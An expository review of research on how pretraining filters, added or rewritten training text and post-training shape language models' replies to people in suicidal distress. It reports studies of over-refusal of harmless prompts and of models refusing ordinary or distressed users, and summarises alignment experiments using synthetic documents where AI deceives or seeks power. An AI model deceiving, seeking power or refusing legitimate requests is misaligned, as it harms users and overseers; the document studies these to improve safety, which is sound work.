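The most relevant filter, from Microsoft's *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), labels pages that promote a harm "toxic", pages that discuss it "topical", and everything else safe. The harms are hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-inflicted harm. The last category includes substance abuse and extreme dieting as well as self-harm. Within it, clinical guidelines on eating disorders are topical, while a page that romanticizes suicide is toxic.

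The researchers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o and had it label a million pages from each of three corpora. The table gives the results for self-inflicted harm.

| Corpus | Pages that promote it | Pages that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% |

FineWeb, a cleaned corpus, has a larger share of both kinds of page than the raw crawl. Mendu and colleagues point out that FineWeb's quality filters remove many shopping pages, which leaves a higher proportion of pages about health and society. General cleaning can therefore concentrate self-harm text. In FineWeb, self-inflicted harm was the largest of the five toxic categories.

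Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation account for 91% of the pages that GPT-4o labelled as promoting self-inflicted harm. The paper doesn't report how many of the pages about suicidal ideation encourage suicide and how many are disclosures by people in distress. If GPT-4o often confused the two, a filter based on its labels would remove messages that a model needs to learn to recognize.

Two in-house experts classified 491 web pages to check the labels, and their agreement was fairly high (0.77). Only 12 of the pages promoted self-inflicted harm, and 38 discussed it. GPT-4o identified the harmful pages with 83% recall and 59% precision, the lowest precision for any of the five harms. These figures are consistent with it finding 10 of the 12 and wrongly flagging seven others. Because there were so few harmful pages, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 55% to 95%. Measuring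 recall to within five percentage points would take roughly 220 harmful pages.

How well the instructions work also depends heavily on the model that follows them. With the same instructions, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages across all five harms, but a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found only 3%. A developer who switched models would have to test the filter again.

Running GPT-4o over trillions of tokens would be too expensive, so the researchers used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer. It scored 88% for both precision and recall on self-inflicted harm. However, those scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, not human ones. If both models wrongly labeled a recovery story as harmful, HarmFormer's label was counted as correct.

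There is some evidence that HarmFormer is no more accurate than its teacher, although in principle it could be. When Rathi and Radford trained strong classifiers on labels from weaker ones, the token-level classifiers outperformed their teacher, but those that classified whole documents, as HarmFormer does, did worse than theirs. On a separate set of short texts with human labels, HarmFormer had a precision of 64% and a recall of 84% for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm combined.

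HarmFormer takes in at most 1,024 tokens, well under a thousand words. It could therefore also miss the later replies in a long forum thread unless the developer splits the page.

Mendu and colleagues gave six existing base models the beginnings of passages from web pages and had the models complete them. For self-inflicted harm, 14.8% of the continuations were toxic when the beginning was safe or topical, the highest rate for any harm, and 72% were toxic when the beginning was toxic. The researchers had cut each passage where a toxic continuation was most likely, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. The experiment shows that base models can go from discussing self-harm to promoting it. It doesn't show whether filtering would prevent this, because the researchers did not train a model on filtered text.

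### What the errors cost

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages that promote self-harm. The number of acceptable pages a filter removes by mistake is

acceptable pages removed = harmful pages removed × (1 − precision) / precision

The table applies this to HarmFormer's score against GPT-4o's labels and to GPT-4o's score against the human experts.

| | 88% precision, 88% recall | 59% precision, 83% recall |
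|---|---|---|
| Harmful pages removed | 880 | 830 |
| Harmful pages left in | 120 | 170 |
| Acceptable pages removed | 120 | 577 |

The two filters remove similar numbers of harmful pages, but the second removes almost five times as many acceptable ones as the first. The real figures would also depend on the corpus. If the corpus had more recovery stories for each harmful page, the same filter would remove more acceptable pages for each harmful one.

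Filtering would also remove some pages that aren't harmful. Mendu and colleagues found that, across all types of harm, most of the pages HarmFormer wrongly flagged reported something harmful without endorsing it. They don't list the wrongly flagged pages about self-harm, but those are probably similar. A recovery story may describe how ill the writer was, and a candid peer may admit to having felt the same despair. A prevention page may list warning signs that also appear in dangerous posts. Losing recovery stories would be especially bad because randomized trials suggest that they slightly reduce suicidal thoughts.

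A filter for harmful pages is most likely to miss affectionate encouragement, unfamiliar spellings and posts whose meaning depends on the message they answer. Replies that sound kind could therefore make up a larger share of the harmful replies after filtering than before.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labeling errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. When the labels were already fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold partly compensated by removing more of the unwanted text, but it also made the models worse at everything else. In filtering for self-harm, a lower threshold would also remove more recovery stories and peer support.

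### Can a model recognize what it has rarely seen?

A filter that removes harmful text may also remove what a model needs to recognize it. In Longpre and colleagues' strictest test, the classifier removed 39% of C4. The models' score for generating toxic text fell by 52%, but their score for identifying it also fell, by 5.2%, even though the researchers had fine-tuned every model on the identification tasks. Milder filtering had smaller effects on both scores.

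Accuracy fell by about seven and nine percentage points on two sets of examples meant to fool classifiers, but by only one or two points on the other two datasets. A modest average loss could therefore hide a larger one on some kinds of message. These results don't show that accuracy falls most on subtle messages, because ToxiGen, one of the datasets with a small loss, also contains adversarial and implicit hate speech. The strictest filter also left much less data for training, which may explain part of the decline.

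The result applies to distress only by analogy. The filter targeted abusive language and might miss a polite post that praises starvation. Recognizing an insult is also a different task from recognizing despair. The study is a good reason to test recognition after filtering for self-harm, but its results can't be used to predict how much recognition would be lost.

Removing harmful text may also make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus different amounts of text from an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The table gives toxicity scores (0 to 100, lower is better) before and after several attempts to correct the models.

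| Correction | C4 only | With 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful replies | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The base model trained on the forum text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it improved far more with preference training. Fine-tuning on examples produced little difference between the two models. The researchers also steered the models by changing their internal activity, which worked best when forum text made up about 10% of the corpus and helped less at higher shares.

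Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing unrelated abilities. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity did identify toxic text about one percentage point better when the models had been trained on a lot of forum text.

A model that has seen pro-self-harm communities might likewise be easier to train not to imitate them. But open hostility is easier to identify than affectionate encouragement, and 10% is several times the share of harmful self-harm pages in any of the three corpora. A model might also learn the same distinction from pages that describe or criticize these communities, which the study didn't test. Its results are a reason to compare keeping harmful posts with removing them before filtering them all out, but they don't justify adding more.

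### Removing a subject from the model

Rathi and Radford tested how thoroughly filtering can remove a field of knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering did less damage than document filtering to the neighbouring subject of biology.

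The models were then trained to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model distinguished the two poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The task was easier than in the studies of toxicity, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A model that has never seen medical text can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, but the filtered models struggled to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Similarly, a model that had seen little text about self-harm might recognize the subject of a message but confuse a recovery story with a disclosure of immediate danger. If its developer then trained it to refuse unfamiliar subjects, it might turn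 away the people who most need a response.

Medical terms are easier to label than a phrase like "keep going", whose meaning depends on the post it answers. Token-level filtering therefore looks promising for explicit instructions, but its success with medical content is weak evidence that it could remove a harmful way of answering people.

### Does the benefit last?

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on collections in which between 0 and 9.6% of the images were unsafe. Across that range, the share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4%, and most of the increase came from the first few per cent of unsafe images. Even a model trained on no unsafe images could apparently combine safe elements into an unsafe picture. Developers also change models a great deal after pretraining, which can undo some of what filtering achieved.

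The researchers then fine-tuned every model on attractive images that four safety classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output still rose, by 8.7 percentage points in the model with the cleanest training data. The gap between that model and the one with the most unsafe training data narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points, so filtering still helped, but less than before. The fine-tuning aimed to make the pictures look better and included no safety training, so it resembles only part of a chatbot's training.

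Two other results suggest that filtering might do little for ordinary disclosures. Unsafe training images affected the output only when the prompts tried to elicit something unsafe. With harmless prompts, about 1% of generated images were unsafe whatever the training data. For self-harm, the researchers found no significant link between unsafe training data and unsafe output. They suggest that filtering has less effect on categories that depend on context than on nudity.

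This is the weakest comparison with distress, because generating a picture of self-harm is very different from replying to someone who feels hopeless. The practical lesson for chatbot developers is to test the finished assistant as well as the base model.

### Filtering against the checklist

For each item on the checklist for a good reply, the table lists the effect of a filter that removes pages promoting self-harm. These effects are inferences from the evidence above.

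| A good reply | Likely effect of filtering |
|---|---|
| Withholds method detail | Helps if the filter catches most of the pages that contain such detail |
| Avoids presenting suicide as a solution | Helps by removing examples of encouragement |
| Acknowledges the person | Little benefit; harm if candid peer replies disappear too |
| Offers credible hope | Little benefit; harm if recovery stories disappear too |
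| Asks directly | Almost none, because most of the remaining replies don't ask |
| Connects the person to human help | Removes some advice against treatment but adds no referrals |
| Stays engaged | Little benefit; harm if disclosures become unfamiliar and the model refuses them |

The case for filtering is strongest for method detail. Once a model has learned a fact, post-training may only teach it to withhold that fact, and someone with access to the model's parameters can undo that training. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much new text after token removal as after a leading method for making a trained model forget. But filtering only limits what a model learns from its training data. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a chatbot that searches the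 web could also retrieve it.

Filtering does much less to fix replies that leave out something important. In the invented mixture of speakers, removing every member of the harmful community barely changed how often replies asked about safety. A developer has to add or reweight text, or train the assistant further after pretraining, to supply the missing questions and referrals. Tice and colleagues compared filtering with adding examples, but for text about AI rather than crisis conversation.

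A developer who filters for self-harm would do best to start with pages that give instructions or openly encourage harm, and to have people review a sample of what the filter removes. A broader filter might catch more of the affectionate encouragement, but would probably also remove many replies a model should learn from.

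## What does adding, reweighting or rewriting training text achieve?

Filtering can't supply questions and referrals, so a developer who wants them has to change the remaining text or add more. The experiments on these methods cover toxic language, harmful requests and the behaviour of AI systems. Nobody appears to have added or rewritten crisis conversation during pretraining and then tested how the model answers people in distress.

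### Four ways to change the text

The simplest method is to change how often the model sees a source. If a source makes up a share *p* of the corpus and the developer samples it *k* times as often, its new share is

new share = *kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*)

Counselling transcripts that made up 0.02% of a corpus would rise to about 0.2% with *k* = 10. The model would train on each transcript ten times, which gives the transcripts more weight but adds no new situations.

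The developer can add synthetic examples to cover new situations. Someone describes the desired behaviour in writing, a language model uses that description to generate thousands of varied documents, and the developer checks a sample and mixes the rest into the corpus.

In rewriting, a classifier finds harmful pages in the existing training data, and a language model revises each one to keep the facts but explain the danger. A post that praises starvation might become an explanation of why such praise appeals to someone who is ill.

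Tagging marks harmful text without changing it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split documents into sentences, scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from all the sentences and their markers. To get civil text, the researchers started the output with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of the output was 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model.

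Tagging reduced toxicity more than filtering did and harmed general ability less. Reweighting the training text to favor high-scoring sentences reduced toxicity only slightly and made the model noticeably worse at other things. These models had just 124 million parameters, and the classifier that supplied the tags also scored the results.

A developer who wanted to tag crisis conversation would need a different classifier, one that reads each reply together with the post it answers, because the right tag for a reply like "keep going" depends on that post.

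### Adding good and bad examples of AI behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* is the best-controlled experiment on adding text. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data with other text. For others, they added synthetic articles, stories and lecture notes about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI acts as its developers would want in the positive documents and deceives people or seeks power in the negative ones.

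The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 questions and none about the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column covers only those 2,671 questions, after all the models had the same post-training and with a system prompt calling the model helpful, honest and harmless.

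| Text about AI | Base model, situations in the documents | Base model, new situations | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Positive text added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Positive text added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Negative text added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Negative text added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |

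Adding positive text worked much better than removing negative text. Most of the benefit remained after post-training, and it extended to situations that the documents didn't cover. However, adding the text also lowered average scores on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

The ordinary base model scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. The model trained on positive text may have partly just learned which answer people prefer.

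The results for negative text are harder to explain. The model trained on it throughout was slightly worse than the ordinary model before post-training but clearly better afterwards, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, much as forum text made toxicity easier to correct in Li and colleagues' experiment. But a model given negative text only in midtraining was worse than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance, and they cannot clearly explain several of the patterns.

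If crisis conversation behaves the same way, harmful threads would matter more in a midtraining mix than scattered through trillions of tokens of ordinary text. A developer with limited time should therefore check the midtraining data first.

The kind of positive text also mattered. Adding fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kind and steadfast AI companion, worked far less well than adding documents about the relevant choices. This may be because too much of the fiction was plot and scenery, or because the stories were too unlike the test.

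### Why distress may be different

Unlike a counselling transcript, a document about how an AI assistant behaves describes the character that the model will later play. The test questions also identified the base models as AI systems. *Story Imprinting* suggests that an assistant picks up habits from helpful human characters too, but probably less readily than from a character that is explicitly an AI. A developer could reduce this difference by writing dialogues in which an AI assistant responds to the person in distress.

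Responding to someone in distress is also harder to capture in documents than the task Tice and colleagues studied. Their models chose between two actions, and the researchers had generated about 2,800 positive documents for each situation in the first group. A good response to a disclosure can take many forms and may need several messages. The study's negative documents also described choices that most readers would recognise as bad, but a member of a pro-eating-disorder group can encourage harm in friendly language.

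Pretraining probably affected the final model's behavior more in this experiment than it would affect how a commercial assistant responds to people in distress. The safety examples in the experiment's post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not the deception and power-seeking that the test measured. Commercial developers train their assistants directly on suicide and self-harm, which may reduce the effect of what a model learned about distress in pretraining.

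### Rewriting and tagging harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters using rewritten text, synthetic examples and tags. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A language model then rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 in formats such as a podcast, a lesson or a conversation between a parent and child. It turned pages scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

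The researchers also scattered a warning tag through unsafe text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and drops the half for which the model predicts the tag with the highest probability.

After pretraining, every model had the same safety training and then further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

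| Pretraining text | Complied |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| Also with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Also with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Also with tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model worse, which is another reason not to rely on filtering alone. Tags worked much better when the researchers introduced them in pretraining rather than later. When they introduced tags only in fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests.

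However, these figures all concern requests, and the same procedure could damage a model's replies to disclosures. The scoring instructions assign 3 points to a brief mention of self-harm without details, so a forum post admitting to self-harm might qualify for rewriting. The rewriting prompts specify text suitable for schoolchildren, with every sentence safe by itself. The result might be a good lesson about self-harm, but it would no longer contain the words of someone who needs help. If the post scored 4, it could become a request followed by a refusal, which could teach the model to refuse people who disclose self-harm.

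Errors in scoring add to the risk. One model the researchers tested as a scorer gave 4 points to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing a "suggestion of self-harm". They chose a different model for the final scores, but their list of phrases for measuring harmful content about suicide includes "suicide hotline". By that measure, a page that tells people where to find help looks more harmful than one that doesn't.

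The models may also refuse too much. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on a set of harmless questions about sensitive subjects. On other tests, Minder and colleagues found that the finished model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6 to 17.2% for their own models. When they applied their own post-training to its base model, the refusal rate fell to 17.3%, but the model became easier to attack. Most of the excess refusals therefore seem to come from post-training rather than the rewritten pages.

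A safer way to rewrite crisis threads would be to change only the harmful replies and leave the distressed person's message as it is. The model would still train on people's own descriptions of despair, but with better replies after them.

### When to add the text

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, added the same rewritten pages, refusals and tags to the training of three models, starting at the beginning for one, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens for another, and after 60% for the third. The second and third models trained only on safe pages until then, and a fourth model did so throughout.

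The best time to introduce the new text depended on how the model generated its replies. With ordinary generation, base models were safest when the new text was introduced after 20% or 60% of training, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% was best. With the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, starting at the beginning was usually best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

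Models that started training on the new text earlier also saw more of it, so the study doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. But seeing more of the text did not consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

Research is mixed on whether to add text late in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added synthetic documents about compassion to a finished base model, notes that a model may best retain what it was trained on last, but that mixing the documents in from the start might work better. Minder and colleagues found that text about values worked better when added early than late, and that this advantage grew with larger models and longer training. On moral dilemmas, the gap rose from about 4 percentage points to 19. Most of the benefit appeared only when the post-training examples were in the same style as the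 pretraining text.

The effects of text added late in training can also be fragile. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that documents explaining a model's intended behaviour can change what it learns from identical fine-tuning afterwards. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect and then tried to undo it. Their models assigned crews to trading ships in a fictional world, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. One model was midtrained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice. It followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%.

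The model still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often in conversation. Likewise, a few post-training examples of bare referrals could override midtraining on crisis support, and asking the model about good practice wouldn't reveal the change. The setting was artificial, and the researchers don't know how closely their training resembles commercial practice. But their models had up to 110 billion parameters, far more than the others in this section.

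Baines and colleagues also found that documents describing a rule worked less well than documents showing a model following it. This finding and the poor results for fiction suggest that a developer should add conversations that demonstrate good support, not only articles about it.

### A mixture for distress

A developer trying this in a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens could set aside one per cent, or a billion tokens, the same share that Tice and colleagues used. The division below is an untested starting point for an experiment.

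| Part | Tokens | What it contains | What it should teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor-style dialogues | 400 million | Whole conversations, some with a human counsellor and some with an AI assistant | Asking before advising, asking about suicide, making a plan |
| Annotated peer replies | 300 million | Forum posts and replies, good and bad, with a short comment after each reply | Which parts of a peer's answer to copy |
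| Recovery threads | 200 million | Complete threads with the replies in order, including relapses | Credible hope, and how people in recovery write |
| Gloomy but ordinary text | 100 million | Song lyrics, jokes and complaints about work, with suitable replies | Not treating every sad sentence as an emergency |

In a dialogue that opens with "I can't see the point of anything lately", the counsellor might say that this sounds exhausting and ask how long it has been going on. The person answers, "dunno. a while." The counsellor then asks plainly whether the person has been thinking about suicide, without offering advice first. The rest should vary across dialogues. The person might say no, and the trouble turns out to be about work, or they might say yes and work out with the counsellor who could be with them tonight. In some dialogues, the person should also reject the first suggestion, as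 real people do.

The annotations could follow the method of Minder and colleagues, who inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about a tenth of their documents. Comments in the assistant's own voice taught values better than third-person comments or summaries, and commenting on both harmful and harmless documents worked better than commenting on only one kind. If a peer replies that last winter felt the same and that it always passes, the comment might be: "Sharing that was kind. I haven't lived through a winter like that and can't promise it will pass, so I would ask what has been happening." If a warm reply encourages a dangerous diet, the comment would have to point that out.

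Before training, the developer would remove method details, body weights, calorie counts, names and places. The developer could keep the harmful peer replies as context but mask the loss on them. The developer would also train more models, each leaving out a different part of the mixture, to find out which parts help.

The mixture should help most with the checklist items that filtering can't improve, such as asking directly and staying engaged. But the gain could be smaller than in the invented mixture of speakers, because a model may learn that counsellors ask about safety but not ask about it itself.

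### Where the conversations would come from

Real counselling transcripts are scarce. The collection that Althoff and colleagues studied was unusually large, at 80,885 text conversations. Assuming 42.6 messages per conversation and 20 tokens per message, it would come to about 70 million tokens, or about a sixth of what the dialogue portion needs. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) lists sensitivity, privacy restrictions and the cost of preparing transcripts as reasons researchers increasingly use synthetic dialogues instead.

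Getting consent to use crisis conversations is harder than getting enough of them. The American helpline Crisis Text Line used to share anonymised conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had created to make customer service software. It stopped in 2022, days after Politico reported the arrangement. The helpline had disclosed data sharing in its terms of service, but someone texting for help in a crisis is unlikely to read them.

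Forum members who posted publicly years ago didn't agree to this use either, and deleting a post doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues found that models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it appears many times in the training data, so giving recovery threads more weight also increases the chance that a model repeats someone's story. Removing names helps only partly, because an unusual combination of events can identify a person to anyone who knows them. A developer could ask recovery groups and former helpline users to contribute conversations after the crisis has passed, and let them read and edit the text first. This would produce far less text, and only from people who are doing well enough to take part.

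Synthetic dialogues avoid most of these problems but don't sound like real conversations. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* compares real, partly real and synthetic counselling in ten English and Mandarin datasets. In the synthetic conversations, the client's distress often declines much as it does in real ones, but the speakers respond less closely to what the other has just said. A model trained on them might learn that a conversation about despair ends in relief without learning what brings relief. It might also learn the inattention that Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues found in many replies to r/SuicideWatch posts.

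*CounselTraj* (2026) finds that synthetic conversations are shorter than real ones, and that synthetic clients tend to reveal a great deal at the start and less as the conversation goes on. Human clients open up gradually and often give only a brief answer or a sign that they are listening. One dataset in the comparison resembled the synthetic ones, possibly because its creators had a language model write the clients' lines to protect their privacy. Protecting privacy this way may therefore remove the hesitation that a supportive model most needs to learn to handle.

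Other measures can miss these faults. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (2025) found that speakers took turns about as often in synthetic therapy sessions as in real ones, but the synthetic utterances were shorter and more structured. Human judgement is a better test. In *Graph2Counsel* (2026), experts ranked synthetic dialogues on the counsellor's competence, collaboration with the client, safety and natural flow. A developer could ask clinicians to rank a sample of dialogues from the mixture on the same criteria, and ask people who have been through a crisis to judge whether the client sounds real.

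Cultural variety is probably the easiest thing to lose without noticing. If one language model writes 400,000 dialogues of a thousand tokens each, they will all share its habits. Its clients may discuss their feelings as readily as an American therapy patient, and its counsellors may suggest services that don't exist in the user's country. Real people may describe despair as tiredness or chest pain, or talk about shame before their family or God. Tice and colleagues used six models to write their documents, which may help with style, but models trained on similar web text are likely to share the same gaps. Dialogues written by counsellors and former clients from different countries would help more. The developer could give those dialogues extra weight, provided there are enough of them to keep the model from memorising a few people's stories.

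## How far does post-training correct the default reply?

Models go through post-training whatever the developer does to the corpus, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe working on replies to people at risk during this stage. Both companies report large gains since the summer of 2025. Tests by other researchers suggest that the best current models seldom write anything openly harmful to someone in distress, but that most replies still leave out something a clinician would include.

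### From a policy to a reply

Correction starts with a written policy. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. Under Anthropic's much shorter public protocol, Claude should respond with empathy, refer the person to trained help, encourage them to contact people they trust, and avoid acting as a therapist. The protocol mentions evidence-based frameworks but doesn't name any safe-messaging guidelines, so outsiders can't tell from it which guidelines to check the training against.

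Experts then turn the policy into examples. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI in 2025, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating replies from different models. To the message "I can't see the point of anything lately", a clinician might reply that this sounds exhausting and ask whether the person has thought about suicide. In reward training, if the model produces four replies and the raters prefer the one with a question, questions become more likely.

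Clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable agreed 71 to 77% of the time. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement if half the replies were good. A reward based on one clinician's verdicts would therefore partly teach the model that clinician's taste.

Classifiers and helpline banners run alongside the model without changing it. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Slingshot AI, describe such a system in *Beyond Simulations*. It is part of Ash, the company's mental health chatbot. A fast model flags any user message that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower one checks the flagged messages. If the slower model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, whatever Ash has written.

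To test the whole system, the researchers took 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to research use. A language model searched them for signs of risk, and psychologists reviewed the conversations that it had flagged but the classifier had missed. They found no case of suicide risk without crisis resources, and three mentions of self-injury for which neither Ash nor the banner had offered any. Psychologists would not have seen a conversation that both automatic checks missed, so the true counts could be higher. The audit checked only whether resources appeared and did not assess the quality of Ash's replies.

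OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. In February 2026, it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who may get a notification if the user seems to need support. Such measures can protect people even if the model's own replies stay the same, so safety figures from a live product don't measure the effect of training alone.

### The companies' own figures

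In October 2025 OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model followed the company's taxonomies of desired and undesired behavior in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the August version. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the model should do better than these scores in ordinary use. But the taxonomies guided both the training and the automatic scoring, so the rise from 77% to 91% shows that the model learned OpenAI's policy better without showing whether that policy helps people.

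The next model didn't keep all of the improvement. The table shows scores OpenAI published in November 2025 for three versions of its faster chat model. "Mental health" here mostly means psychosis, mania and delusions.

| Test | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | GPT-5.1, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
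| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The first row is the closest match to disclosures, and the second to requests for harmful information. On these tests, the October update greatly improved replies to requests but not to expressions of intent. Yet in October, OpenAI had reported that the score for expressions of intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3% between what appear to be the same two versions. The company revises its tests from time to time, and the gain it reported seems to have depended on which test it used.

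Later figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting rates. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on tests in which the danger becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. The card also says that OpenAI changed the composition of the model's pretraining data as part of its general alignment work. It doesn't connect those changes to distress, but they make it harder to attribute gains between models to post-training alone.

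Anthropic's tests separate single messages from conversations. These are the shares of appropriate responses that Anthropic reported in December 2025:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several messages | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversation that an older model had begun | 36% | 73% | 91% |

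Opus 4.1, the oldest of the three, was already close to perfect on single messages, but it failed in nearly half of the longer scenarios. A high score on single messages is therefore weak evidence about how a model will handle a conversation.

Newer Claude models haven't improved steadily either. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on its chat site had largely fixed this. In Anthropic's September tests of Mythos 5.1, the site's safety instructions again improved the handling of harmful requests. A system prompt can be very effective, as the clinicians' protocol in Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues' study also suggests. But it doesn't change the model's underlying habits, and other companies that build on the same model have to write their own instructions.

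### Training on counsellors' conversations

A developer could also train a model directly on what crisis counsellors write. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE*, using transcripts from Sahar, an Israeli suicide-prevention chat service whose trained volunteers answer in Hebrew and Arabic. For each language, they selected 1,000 conversations that the counsellors had rated as effective, used 800 to fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 12B, and kept 200 for testing. They gave the model each conversation from the beginning but masked the loss on the other person's words, so it was not trained to write like someone in distress.

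The researchers sorted counsellors' messages into four kinds: reflecting a feeling back, prompting the person to say more, suggesting a next step, and neutral. They checked whether the model, CARE, chose the same kind of message as the real counsellor had at that point. CARE matched the counsellor 53% of the time in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic, significantly more often than three untuned models given the same supportive instructions. Nobody had labelled the training examples by kind, so CARE must have learned some of the pattern from the conversations.

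Kursuncu and colleagues found that tuning on r/Anxiety replies made models less supportive. CARE suggests that tuning on replies from trained helpers can have a different result, though the two studies measured different things. CARE used only automatic measures, and the model that labelled data for its strategy classifier was poor at identifying suggestions (an F1 of 49%). High overlap with counsellors' wording could also come from set phrases that Sahar's volunteers repeat. The counsellors had rated their own conversations, and no clinician judged whether the model's replies were safe. Astrin and colleagues designed CARE to offer drafts to a counsellor, who decides what to send, so an inappropriate suggestion would do less harm than one from an unsupervised chatbot.

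### What outside tests find

Early outside tests focused on which questions a chatbot would answer. In 2025 McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had already rated how risky each question was. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, but they didn't reliably distinguish between the middle levels of risk. Stamatis and colleagues put the same questions to three newer OpenAI models and to Ash, without its classifier and banner. The table shows how often each one answered directly.

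| Clinicians' rating of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Medium risk | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High risk | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high risk | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.1 answered more than twice as many high-risk questions directly as GPT-5 did, so newer models aren't always more cautious. Most of GPT-5.1's answers to the riskiest questions were to a single question.

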